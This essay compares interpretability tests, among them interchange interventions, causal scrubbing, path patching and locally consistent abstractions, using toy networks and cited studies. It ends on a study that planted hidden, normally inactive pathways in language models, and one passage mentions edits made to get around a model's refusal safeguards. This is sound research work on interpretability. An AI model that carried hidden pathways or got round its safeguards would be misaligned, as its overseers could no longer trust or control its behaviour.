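Four of the eight settings cannot be reduced to edge interventions on A, because the paths A-B-D and A-B-C-D carry different inputs although both begin with the edge from A to B. B must then have one value for D and another for C. Causal inference calls such a node a recanting witness, like a witness who tells one person something and then retracts it in front of another. Later papers credit the idea to *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005), which investigates the conditions on the graph under which experiments can determine the effect along chosen paths.

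People and other natural systems can't be rerun, so experiments on them can't always determine the effect along a single path. Let A be a drug, B a side effect that half of patients have with or without the drug, and C an exact copy of B. D is 1 if B and C agree and 0 otherwise. In one population, the drug never changes whether a patient has the side effect. In another, it prevents the side effect in everyone who would otherwise have it and causes it in everyone else. A trial that gives each patient one treatment gets identical data from both populations: half have the side effect, and D is always 1. Now suppose the drug acted only along A-B-C-D, so that C copied the value B has with the drug, and D compared C with the value B has without it. D would be 1 for everyone in the first population and 0 for everyone in the second. We can't tell from the trial data which population we have, because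 nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove a general version of this. An effect is identified if the causal assumptions and the distribution of the observed data are enough to work it out. They compare two sets of assumptions for graphs in which all the variables are observed:

| Intervention | Assumptions about one treatment assignment at a time | Stronger assumptions that link conflicting assignments |
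|---|---|---|
| Node | Identified | Identified |
| Edge, not reducible to node | Not identified | Identified |
| Path, not reducible to edge | Not identified | Not identified |

An ideal randomized trial could check the weaker assumptions, but generally not the stronger ones, which concern, for example, how a patient's side effect under one drug relates to the same patient's survival under another. Linear models with independent, normally distributed errors are an exception to the bottom row. All path interventions are identified in these models, because their assumptions also determine how a node's values under two conflicting treatments are related.

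With a neural network, a researcher can avoid this difficulty more directly by running the same network on both inputs, reusing any random numbers, recording both values of B, and sending one to C and the other to D. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen make a similar point when they remark that it may be possible to construct such joint responses for logic gates in a digital circuit. When a network contains a recanting witness, the path's effect can therefore still be measured with an extra run, but a test that omits that run can miss the effect.

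### A wrong hypothesis that passes 18 interchanges

The following network has such an effect. The input x is a bit. B outputs x. C stores a pair (p, q), with p taken from B and q taken directly from x. D outputs B AND q, unless p differs from both B and q, in which case it outputs NOT (B AND q). In an ordinary run, B, p and q all equal x, so the network outputs x.

In H, B′ and C′ both equal x, and D′ is B′ AND C′. There is no edge from B′ to C′, so the hypothesis includes the claim that B matters to D directly but not through C. That claim is wrong, because p determines whether D reverses its answer.

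One can check every interchange intervention that takes its replacement values from ordinary runs:

- With no node replaced, there are 2 cases. L and H both output x.
- With B replaced, there are 2 base inputs and 2 source inputs, so 4 cases. C's p changes along with B, so p and B are equal and D does not reverse its answer. L outputs s AND x, as H does.
- With C replaced, there are again 4 cases. Both entries of C's pair come from the same source, so p equals q. L and H both output x AND s.
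- With both nodes replaced from their own sources, there are 8 cases. Again p equals q, and both graphs output the AND of the two sources.

L and H agree on all 18 cases, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Some of these cases replace B while fixing C at its base value, which correctly tests the direct edge, but none of them changes p alone.

The tree makes the gap visible. Its copies A₁, A₂ and A₃ supply B, p and q respectively, which gives eight possible combinations:

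| B (from A₁) | p (from A₂) | q (from A₃) | Output of L | Output of H | Interchanges that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **0** | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

L and H disagree only on the two rows that no ordinary interchange produces, so repeating the 18 cases or weighting them differently would not distinguish L from H.

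Causal scrubbing finds the error. Because H has no edge from B′ to C′, the algorithm treats B as unimportant when it computes C, and takes p from a random input. The other draws have to match x exactly, so B and q keep their base value. On the base input 1, the network is equally likely to receive (1, 1, 1) and output 1, or receive (1, 0, 1) and output 0. On the base input 0, it is equally likely to receive (0, 0, 0) and output 0, or receive (0, 1, 0) and output 1. Its accuracy against the label x falls from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The algorithm tries only four of the eight combinations, fewer than the interchanges do, but because H lacks the edge, those four include the two that expose the error.

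A recursive interchange also finds it. The researcher first runs L on 1 with B fixed at 0, which makes C equal to (0, 1), and then runs L on 1 with C fixed at that pair. In the second run, B is 1, so D computes 1 AND 1 = 1 and then reverses it to 0. In H, the first run leaves C′ at 1 because C′ does not use B′, and the final output is 1. If a researcher tested all eight combinations equally often, L and H would agree on six, for an accuracy of 75%.

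One could also check C directly. Replacing B on the base input 1 changes C from (1, 1) to (0, 1), whereas under H, C should not change. But in a trained network, this check would reject nearly every claim that an edge is missing, because most activations shift a little when an earlier one does. It is more useful to check whether the shift affects anything later. In this example it does so only when D receives a pair that no single input produces, so one may reasonably doubt whether such a failure should count against H.

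Path patching gives a further view of the same network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a claim about paths by comparing two averages:

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect) / (average total effect)

The unexplained effect is the change in output when the unimportant paths carry another input, and the total effect is the change when all paths carry it. If the two inputs are independent random bits, they differ half the time, so the total effect averages 0.5. If the claim is that A-B-C-D is the only unimportant path, replacing p changes the output whenever the inputs differ, so the unexplained effect also averages 0.5 and the score is 0%.

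The opposite claim, that A-B-C-D is the only important path, scores 100%. When p differs from both B and q, D's reversed answer equals p, so the output matches the value carried by that path. Adding A-B-D to the important paths lowers the score to 50%. For example, if the base input is 1 and the other input is 0, D receives (1, 1, 0) and wrongly outputs 0.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. A researcher who stopped at a score of 100% here would wrongly conclude that the direct edge from B to D has no effect. On the base input 1, changing B only along that edge changes the output from 1 to 0.

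### The dispute over strictness and expressiveness

In their 2023 comparison, Jenner and colleagues called treeification stricter. The commenter who preferred "more expressive" was Jenny Nitishinskaya, a co-author of causal scrubbing.

The 18-case network supports calling causal scrubbing "stricter" if the hypothesis stays the same, because ordinary interchanges accept H and causal scrubbing rejects it. Causal scrubbing rejects H because it changes p separately, which a nested interchange can also do without a tree. The rejection also depends on H having no edge from B′ to C′. Suppose a researcher adds that edge but keeps the rule that C′ equals x, so that C′ ignores B′. Causal scrubbing must then draw p from an input with the same value of B′ as the base input, which makes p equal to x and returns accuracy to 100%. The nested interchange still rejects the hypothesis, because the new edge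 does not change H's outputs.

The added edge is also the best evidence that causal scrubbing is "more expressive". The two versions of H compute the same values under every intervention, so no interchange test can distinguish them, but causal scrubbing gives one 50% and the other 100%. In causal scrubbing, leaving out the edge from B to C means claiming that the information B sends to C can come from any input.

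Nitishinskaya's example, a first-layer head that matters only to one head in the second layer, is likewise a claim about edges. If the second layer has eight heads and the first layer also feeds directly into the output, a first-layer head has nine outgoing edges, and her hypothesis is that only one of them matters. A graph without copies can represent this by leaving out the other eight. Treeification adds a way to test it, by changing what the head sends along those eight edges while keeping the ninth the same.

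Some claims are about whole paths, and no list of edges can express them. Suppose C stores (p, q), with p taken from B, and feeds two nodes, E and F. E outputs p, F outputs q, and the network adds the two. B matters along B-C-E but not along B-C-F. Every edge on both paths affects the output, so a researcher can't express this difference by leaving out an edge. When C stores (2, 5), the network outputs 7. If the researcher left out the edge from B to C and drew p = 9 from another input, the output would be 9 + 5 = 14, and the researcher could wrongly conclude from the test that they had misunderstood F.

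In the tree, C has one copy for E and another for F. Leaving B out of only F's copy replaces the pair F receives with (9, 5). F takes the 5, so the output is still 7. If F output p + q instead, the network's normal output would be 2 + 7 = 9, and the same replacement would raise it to 2 + 14 = 16.

The functions in H can express this claim without a tree if one defines F′ to use only q. Causal scrubbing would then draw inputs for F that have the same q but may have a different p. It would still compute C separately for E and F, because E must keep the original p. An ordinary interchange can make the same change by replacing B and holding E at its base value. Treeification therefore adds the most expressiveness for hypotheses that only list which parts of a network matter. For a hypothesis that also specifies what each node computes, treeification mostly changes how severely one can test it.

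The two sides disagreed less than their wording suggests. In the replies, Jenner agreed that treeification allows more precise hypotheses. Nitishinskaya regarded treeification as mostly another rewrite, with extra inputs added. She thought of the graph as a source of causal relationships and smaller pieces to reason about, rather than something researchers care about for its own sake. She also pointed out that other methods could use a treeified graph, though they don't encourage it.

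Nitishinskaya also commented that causal scrubbing prescribes which swaps a researcher should make, as well as how to make them, and this seems to me to matter more for the 18-case network. A researcher using interchange interventions could have found the error in H, but would first have had to think of nesting them. Causal scrubbing changed p automatically because H had no edge there. Nitishinskaya did not regard causal scrubbing's restriction to swaps that preserve H's values as fundamental, and thought nobody had yet written up a version without it.

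The table lists how each test can check that B does not matter along a given route. The bottom row refers to the network with E and F, and the other rows refer to the four-node graph. To check that B does matter, a researcher using interchange interventions makes the same replacement and compares the changed output with H's output. A researcher using causal scrubbing compares the scores with and without the relevant part of H.

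| Claim | Interchange with ordinary sources | Recursive interchange | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B does not matter by any route | Replace B, with the same value for C and D | Replace B, with the same or different values for C and D | Leave B out of H; C and D get B from separate random inputs |
| B does not matter to D directly | Replace B and hold C at its base value | Same | Leave out the edge from B to D |
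| B does not matter to D through C | Can change this path only together with another | Replace B, record C, then replace only C | Leave out the edge from B to C |
| B matters through C to E, but not to F | Replace B and hold E at its base value | Same | Leave B out of F's copy of C, or define F′ to ignore p |

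## Testing claims about how variables combine

Ordinary interchange interventions accept a false hypothesis about the 18-case network that causal scrubbing rejects. Interchange interventions can also reject a false hypothesis that causal scrubbing accepts, because only they change H's values and check what H then predicts. This difference matters most for claims about what a node does with the values it receives.

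### Telling AND from OR

Let the input be a bit x that is 0 or 1 equally often. B and C each copy x, D computes B AND C, and a final node compares D with the label, which is also x. The network is always right. H is the same except that D′ computes B′ OR C′.

Causal scrubbing first draws an input for D that has the same value at D′ as the base input. B′ and C′ are always equal, so their OR is x, and the drawn input must have the same x. The inputs drawn for B and C must also have the same x, so no activation changes and accuracy stays at 100%.

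There are again 18 interchanges that replace B, C, both or neither with values from ordinary runs. Write x for the base input and s for the source. D and D′ then compare as follows:

- With no node replaced, L and H both give x, so they agree in 2 cases out of 2.
- With B replaced, L gives s AND x and H gives s OR x. They agree only if s equals x, which is 2 cases out of 4.
- With C replaced, they again agree in 2 cases out of 4.
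- With both replaced from their own sources, they agree only if the two sources are equal, which is 4 cases out of 8.

L and H agree in 10 of the 18 cases, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 56%.

Causal scrubbing misses the error because it runs H only on whole inputs from the dataset. B′ and C′ never differ on those inputs, so the algorithm never computes OR on a 0 and a 1.

Now let the input be two independent bits, u and v. B passes on u, C passes on v, and the label is u AND v. H still has an OR at D′, which puts three of the four inputs in one group:

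| Base input (u, v) | Label | Inputs that D can draw | Chance that the network is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2/3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1/3 |

Scrubbed accuracy falls to the average of the last column, 2/3, so causal scrubbing now detects the error. The next table gives results for other rules at D′, with both of its incoming edges kept. The network computes AND in every case.

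| Rule at D′ | Scrubbed accuracy, shared bit | Interchanges that agree, shared bit | Scrubbed accuracy, independent bits | Interchanges that agree, independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B′ AND C′ | 100% | 18 of 18 | 100% | 100% |
| B′ alone | 100% | 14 of 18 | 75% | 75% |
| B′ OR C′ | 100% | 10 of 18 | 67% | 50% |
| NOT (B′ AND C′) | 100% | 0 of 18 | 100% | 0% |
| B′ and C′ differ | 50% | 5 of 18 | 75% | 25% |

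Causal scrubbing gives three wrong rules a perfect score with a shared bit, but only the reversed rule with independent bits. The reversed rule still scores perfectly because it sorts the inputs into the same two groups as AND. A researcher can catch it without any intervention, since it makes H give the wrong answer on every ordinary input. The OR rule is harder to catch in the shared-bit network, where H gives the right answer on both inputs. Causal scrubbing doesn't detect it there because B and C are perfectly correlated in the data.

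A value-changing swap also works better when the researcher has a prediction to compare it with. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers two components that feed an AND. Noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, changes the output whichever component is patched. Denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, has no effect because the other component is still corrupted, so a researcher without a hypothesis could mistake the patched component for an unimportant one. For an OR, denoising finds both components and noising finds neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs both methods find. In the shared-bit network, with 1 as the clean input and 0 as the corrupted one, either method exposes the false OR because B and C have different values, so L gives 0 and H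 gives 1.

The researcher still has to choose which values to change. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) tests a procedure that intervenes only where the candidate hypotheses make different predictions. In some networks, every candidate predicted that flipping a certain bit would reroute the output, but flipping it did nothing. The procedure never tested that flip because the candidates all made the same prediction about it. In one experiment, the procedure certified agreement in every run, although no candidate matched the network.

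Researchers can also use both kinds of test on the same activation. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied how language models answer "Where is the ball?" when the text states that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. They copied the hidden state that should contain "Alice" into a run on a second story with its own facts. When they moved Alice to a different place in the second story, the answer that the copied state favoured changed to match. In the model Nemotron-H, her new place ranked first among seven candidates 86% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

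They then applied causal scrubbing by drawing the hidden state from other stories. Alice's place gained on the other candidates by a factor of 3.4 when those stories shared only the name. It fell relative to them when the stories shared only the original answer (a factor of 0.62) or only the position of the relevant fact (0.47). The moved-Alice test shows that the model uses the state to look something up in the new story, and the scrubbing test shows that the name is enough for that lookup.

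### A hypothesis that allows no swaps

Jenner and colleagues describe a limiting case in which H has a node for every node of L, and each of H's nodes stores everything it receives from its parents. If all inputs in the dataset are distinct, every draw returns the original input, so causal scrubbing accepts this hypothesis for any network, including an untrained one.

An interchange intervention compares H's output with L's. This hypothesis fails as it stands because H outputs a stored record of the input, which can't be compared with L's "yes" or "no". Giving each node of H the function that L uses could fix this, but H would then be a copy of L, which would pass every interchange without explaining anything. Neither test measures whether H is simpler than the network.

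Less extreme hypotheses benefit in the same way. In the sign-checking network, a hypothesis that B must keep the exact value of p would pass causal scrubbing, even though only the sign matters. Redwood Research prefers more specific hypotheses, other things being equal, but its method doesn't define "specific". It mentions the idea of a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy. In the earlier example with two bits and two copies of the input, a hypothesis that separates the two readings gives the full 4 bits of entropy. A hypothesis that stores everything leaves only the 2 bits of an ordinary run. That is a reduction of 2 bits, so a budget of 1 bit would exclude it.

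Nitishinskaya considers the restriction to value-preserving swaps not fundamental, which suggests another remedy. A modified version of causal scrubbing could sample some inputs that change H's values, then compare the network's output with H's new prediction. This would require H and L to have outputs of the same type.

A commenter on Redwood Research's main post asked for a similar test, which would use interventions that should change the model's behaviour and check that it does change. The reply was that the team had considered such ideas, but the interventions might take the model too far from its normal operation. The test could then fail even if the hypothesis correctly explained how the model worked on the data.

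In the shared-bit network, the swap that reveals the OR sends D a 1 and a 0, which never occur together in the data. If the claim is only about why the network gives correct outputs on the data, AND and OR explain that equally well. But a claim that D computes an OR also covers a 1 and a 0, so it seems fair to test it on that pair.

Causal scrubbing also produces unusual combinations, as when D received 5 and 1 in the five-input example. But it keeps the combinations of H's values as they are in the data, so only details that are irrelevant under H are combined in unusual ways. A value-changing swap can create an unusual combination of H's values themselves, so the team's worry applies more strongly to such swaps.

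### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing compares two averages. If f(x) is the network's score in an ordinary run and f_s(x) its score after scrubbing, the test uses

|E[f(x)] − E[f_s(x)]|

where E is the average over runs. One could instead measure the change in each run and average those changes:

E[|f(x) − f_s(x)|]

The first quantity can never be larger than the second, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a network guesses coin flips it can't see by outputting p, an unrelated random bit in its input. Under the hypothesis that p is unimportant, causal scrubbing takes p from a random input. The network is still right half the time, so the first quantity is 0. But scrubbing makes a right guess wrong in a quarter of the runs and a wrong guess right in another quarter, so the second quantity is 0.5.

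Redwood Research chose the first quantity because noise may drive part of a model's behaviour. Matching every output would require explaining that noise, even for a randomly initialised model that does "nothing interesting". This reasoning holds up in the coin example, where a test based on the average correctly accepts the claim that p does not help the network guess. However, the same test also accepts the false claim that p does not affect the output.

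A commenter on Redwood's appendix gave a more worrying case. A network has learned to output sin(x), but the researcher scores it on data where the right answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, the squares of sin(x) and cos(x) both average 1/2. If scrubbing changed the network's output to cos(x), the mean squared error would stay at 1/2, even though the output at x = 0 would change from 0 to 1.

The commenter proposed comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones. The first answer from Redwood Research was that a researcher who wants to explain why the network computes sin(x) should score it by its distance from sin(x). The commenter objected that researchers often don't know what function a network computes. The second answer was that matching outputs would not be enough either. Suppose the network computes

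sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

and the hypothesis includes only one of the positive terms. If the other two terms share a random input, they cancel, and the output is exactly right. The hypothesis still misses two of the three components.

Researchers who tested causal scrubbing on small graphs with known workings also found false hypotheses that passed because of cancellation. They recommended looking at individual inputs instead of an aggregate such as the share of loss recovered. One commenter defended the average, arguing that if a model has random interference between features, comparing whole output distributions makes a hypothesis look bad for not reproducing the interference, even though understanding the interference would not help predict whether the model's main mechanism will work on new data. Another commenter called the question controversial even among the researchers who developed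 causal scrubbing, and the Redwood team had by then begun to look at individual losses too.

Evidence from a trained model suggests that such errors are not always noise. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a circuit, which is a part of a network proposed to explain a behaviour. Earlier researchers had identified this circuit by hand in GPT-2 small, for the task of completing a sentence with the recipient's name instead of the giver's. Zhang, Geng and colleagues ran the circuit and replaced the rest of the network with average activations. The circuit kept about 96% of the model's average preference for the right name. It gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong.

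Errors are rare on this task, so they barely affect an average. In one test set the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, and a circuit that reproduced none of them could still have agreed with the model 99.1% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues restored some of the attention heads that the circuit had left out, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. A more complete explanation could therefore include the causes of most of these errors. Although these were not full causal scrubbing tests, they are a good reason to report the change on individual inputs alongside the average.

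### A false hypothesis that raises the score

An average can also improve under scrubbing because H contains information that the network doesn't have. In an example from Redwood Research, the input is a number and a game mode, which is equally likely to be EASY or HARD. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled value that is difficult to predict without computing it. The network can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know".

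| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Suppose the network can't compute hashes. A guess is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points on average in EASY mode and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 points in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, which earns (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 points per input.

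According to the false hypothesis, the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct bit in HARD mode. L and H each have only an input node and an output node. Causal scrubbing replaces the input with a random one for which H gives the same answer, runs the network on it, and scores the output against the original question. We assume that the correct bit and the guess are independent and that each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

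If the original input is HARD and its correct bit is 1, half of the matching inputs are also HARD with a correct bit of 1. The network outputs "I don't know" on these and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the network's guess is 1. It outputs that guess, which is the right answer to the original question, and scores 10. The average score on HARD inputs therefore rises from 0 to 5.

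If the original input is EASY, half of the draws are HARD inputs, which lead to "I don't know". The other half give the network's original guess, worth 0.5 points on average, so the average on EASY inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The overall score rises from the network's actual 0.25 to (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times as high.

The correct answers came from the choice of inputs. To find a match for a HARD input, the algorithm has to compute the hash and then select EASY inputs on which the network's guess happens to equal the result.

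A jump this large should raise suspicion, because a true hypothesis would leave the score unchanged. But a researcher might not see the jump if the hypothesis also left out something useful. The gain here could hide an omission that lowers the score by 2.375 points per input.

Redwood Research describes a more natural way for this to happen. A network may use a rule of thumb that does not always apply, along with other components that suppress it. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppression only hurts performance. A hypothesis that omits the suppression will then overstate the rule's contribution, and this can offset the effect of other parts it leaves out.

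Comparing outputs one by one would catch the hash hypothesis, since half of the network's answers change under scrubbing. Running H without any intervention would too, because H outputs a bit on every HARD input and the network never does. Redwood Research's proposed adversary would also catch it. Once the adversary adds that the mode matters, only HARD inputs can replace HARD inputs, and the score drops back to 0.25, a large enough drop to show that the original hypothesis left out something important.

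Rankings of competing explanations can also be wrong when there are no hidden answers. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited reference circuits to make circuits of equal size, then compared how closely each matched the full network with how well it behaved on new examples. On one benchmark task, the measure of how closely circuits matched the network ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 4.5% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, 9.9% when they were averages, and 18.2% when they were zeros.

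### Mechanisms that never affect the output

Both tests compare only the final output, so neither checks a mechanism in H that doesn't affect that output. Jenner and colleagues call such mechanisms "hallucinated circuits". In their extreme case, L and H both have a constant output, so H can contain anything before the last node.

For a less extreme case, let u and v be independent bits again. In L, B copies u, C copies v, and D outputs B and ignores C. In H, B′ is u and D′ outputs B′, but C′ computes whether u and v differ. Replacing B has the same effect on both outputs, and replacing C has no effect on either, so L and H agree under every interchange. Causal scrubbing also gives 100%, whatever it draws for C. Yet the claim about C is wrong, because no function maps C's activation to C′: C is 1 on both (0, 1) and (1, 1), while C′ is 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

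Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange intervention accuracy uses only H's output under an intervention, not its variables, mechanisms or graph. Their method therefore does without H. In a multiple-choice task, for example, the researcher lists the four answer labels and states that a swap should make the model choose the option in the source's position. The method finds the part of the activation that carries this position about as well as a method trained on labelled pairs of prompts, even though nobody has specified how the model finds the right option. Using only outputs is convenient for locating a variable, but it also means that two algorithms with the same outputs under every intervention will always get the same score.

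A preference for simple hypotheses would remove some of these idle parts, including C′ in the example, because deleting it changes none of H's outputs. Jenner and colleagues do not know whether such a preference could fully replace checking the intermediate nodes.

The full condition for causal abstraction from Geiger and colleagues does include that check, but it needs the dictionary that both tests avoid. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) also requires the researcher to supply a dictionary, as functions that translate each activation into a value in H. The paper checks the intermediate steps in two ways. One runs L and H separately up to a given step and tests whether the translated activation equals H's value. The other gives H the translated activation from L's previous step and tests only the next step.

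The second check can't replace the first, because small errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, the whole account could be wrong on half of the inputs. In the example with C′, both checks would fail, since v alone predicts no better than chance whether u and v differ.

These two checks use ordinary runs, so they show whether a value is present but not whether the network uses it. If C did compute whether u and v differ but D did not use the result, C would still pass both. Palumbo and colleagues therefore add two checks that replace the network's activations with H's values and test whether the output stays the same. This requires a second dictionary, which maps H's values to activations.

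## Activations that no single input would produce

Both tests run parts of a network on activations that never arise in ordinary use. Jenner and colleagues explain that this happens in two steps, and an earlier version of the three-path graph shows both steps. B outputs a nonzero number p, C multiplies B's output by p, and D outputs yes if B and C are both positive. Suppose the dataset contains only −2, 3 and 5, so C outputs 4, 9 or 25 in ordinary runs.

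A researcher runs the network on the input 3 but replaces B's output with its value on the input −2. C now receives −2 from B and 3 directly from the input. Both numbers occur in the data, but no single input gives C both. C then outputs −2 × 3 = −6, a value it never produces on a single input. D then computes its output from an activation that is unnatural by itself.

In this run, D also receives −2 from B. When replacement values come from ordinary runs, an unnatural value of C can reach D only alongside the value of B that produced it, because replacing C as well would give it a natural value. In the tree, by contrast, D can receive 5 from its own copy of B and −6 from C. With n inputs in the dataset, there are n³ ways to fill the tree's three input copies. Non-recursive interchanges can produce only 2n² − n of these combinations, because the input copy for the path A-B-C-D must match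 one of the other two. For 100 inputs, that is 19,900 out of 1,000,000, or about 2%.

Causal scrubbing doesn't always use this freedom. As before, Redwood's code accepts the correct hypothesis that D's answer depends only on whether B is positive, because it reads C from an ordinary run. An interchange intervention rejects the same hypothesis, because with −2 as the base input and B's value taken from a run on 3, C becomes −6 and the network outputs no, while the hypothesis implies yes.

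### Constant and duplicated mechanisms

Jenner and colleagues give two examples where it is unclear whether a hypothesis that fails only in such runs is wrong. They also compare the two tests with a third method, locally consistent abstractions, which translates each activation in L into a value in H and leaves outputs unchanged. For every node, computing its activation in L and then translating it must give the same value as translating its parents' activations and then computing the node in H.

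The method compares a node only with its immediate parents, so it never passes an unnatural result further down the network. If the condition held for all possible activations, H would also be a causal abstraction of L. In practice, researchers check the condition on a sample, and they can learn the translations instead of specifying them by hand.

One example is a node that has the same value on all the data but gets it from a complicated mechanism. Let the input be a bit x. B copies x, C outputs 1 if B equals x and 0 otherwise, and D outputs B AND C. C is always 1 in ordinary runs, so suppose hypothesis H treats it as the constant 1. Replacing B with 1 on the base input 0 makes C equal to 0. The network then outputs 0, but H outputs 1.

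This H passes the test for a locally consistent abstraction. Even if the check sets C's two parents to values from different inputs, so that C becomes 0, the translation can map both 0 and 1 to the constant 1. The check on D uses C's value from ordinary runs, so D never receives the 0.

The other example is a network in which B and C are copies of the same circuit and D outputs their mean. B and C each compute f(x), which is 1 or −1 equally often. The hypothesis H includes only B and predicts every output correctly. But if B and C run on different inputs, D can output 0, which it never does when they run on the same input.

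The table gives each method's result for these two hypotheses and for the earlier one with an idle node C′ that is supposed to compute whether two bits differ.

| Hypothesis | Locally consistent abstraction | Interchange | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is a constant | Accepts | Agrees on 17 of 18 swaps | 100% if H has both or neither of C's incoming edges, 75% if it has one |
| Only one of two copies exists | Accepts if both copies get the same input | Half of the swaps at B disagree | Output is 0 in half of the runs |
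| Idle node computes something it doesn't | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Causal scrubbing gives different scores for the constant because the edges in H determine whether C's two parents share an input. If H omits both edges, causal scrubbing by default takes both parents' values from one random input, so C stays at 1. If H omits only one edge, C compares values from two different inputs.

Locally consistent abstractions reject hypotheses with invented mechanisms that the other two tests accept, but may accept a hypothesis that leaves out a real mechanism.

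### Whether the failure should count

The argument for counting the failure against H is that the second copy of f, which H omits, is part of the network. A researcher who used H to predict the effect of disabling B would wrongly expect the network to lose f entirely. Jenner considers this a strong argument for anyone who plans to edit activations, since the edits will create mixtures like those in the test. Explanations that pass stricter tests may also hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but Jenner notes that nobody really knows how far this is true.

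However, a researcher may only want to explain what the network does on actual inputs. Jenner doubts that a second copy is clearly "important for the output" in that case. A stricter test also makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and may require them to include more of the network. This could make anomaly detection fail, where the researcher fits an explanation to normal inputs and raises an alarm when it stops working. If the test requires the explanation to include the mechanism behind the anomaly, the alarm will never go off.

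It helps to ask whether any input outside the dataset could produce the failure. In the network with the bit x, B always equals x, so only an edit can make C equal to 0. It seems fair to disregard that failure if the hypothesis is meant only to explain ordinary runs. But suppose x is a number, B outputs x capped at 10, and the dataset has no x above 10. C is then 1 on all the data but 0 on x = 12. In this case, a mixed run that exposes C's mechanism reveals a failure that could also occur on a real input outside the dataset.

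Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction about interventions that succeed. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse a request, that supports a claim about this edit under the tested conditions, but it doesn't establish that the layer contains the model's refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. By the same reasoning, a failed swap shows that H mispredicts that swap, but concluding that H is also wrong about ordinary inputs requires a further argument.

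### How errors grow downstream

The methods also treat small errors differently, which matters because few hypotheses are exactly right. Locally consistent abstractions measure the error at each node separately and sum the errors. In the other two tests, a small error early in the network can grow at every later step before the outputs are compared.

Jenner and colleagues illustrate this with a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, whose motion is chaotic. L and H run the same simulation of it, L with 64-bit numbers and H with 32-bit numbers. Rounding a value near 1 to 32 bits changes it by up to about 0.00000006. If the system doubles any difference every second, the rounding error grows to about 1 after 24 seconds.

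The local error at each step of H is tiny, but after enough steps L and H give completely different positions for the pendulum, so interchange interventions reject H. Causal scrubbing also rejects H, because it may swap two states that agree to 32 bits, after which L follows a different trajectory. The local score is the better guide to whether H has the right mechanism, and the output score to whether H can predict the result.

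### How far swaps move real activations

These examples are artificial, so it matters how often swaps in trained networks create unnatural activations and whether this misleads anyone. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing individual coordinates will almost always create unnatural activations eventually. Suppose a class's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, which contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this.

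They then tested three methods on Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites them as combinations of a few features), and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS is an interchange intervention that learns which directions in activation space to swap. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another.

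Such a shift can be harmless. In the sign-checking network, a value of B that never occurs with the current q makes no difference as long as its sign is right. But Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which adding the average difference changes an input's class by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The output is the expected one, so the experiment seems to confirm the hypothesis, although the network never reaches that output this way on natural inputs.

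One experiment used a synthetic task with ten classes to compare ordinary DAS with a version trained to keep swapped activations close to natural ones. The measured distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99% for both versions. Accuracy differed when the learned directions were applied to new classes. Over 30 training runs, distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but the effect was modest, with accuracy falling about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance.

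Closeness at the swapped site is a poor guide to whether a particular success is genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun, or "he" or "she" to match a person.

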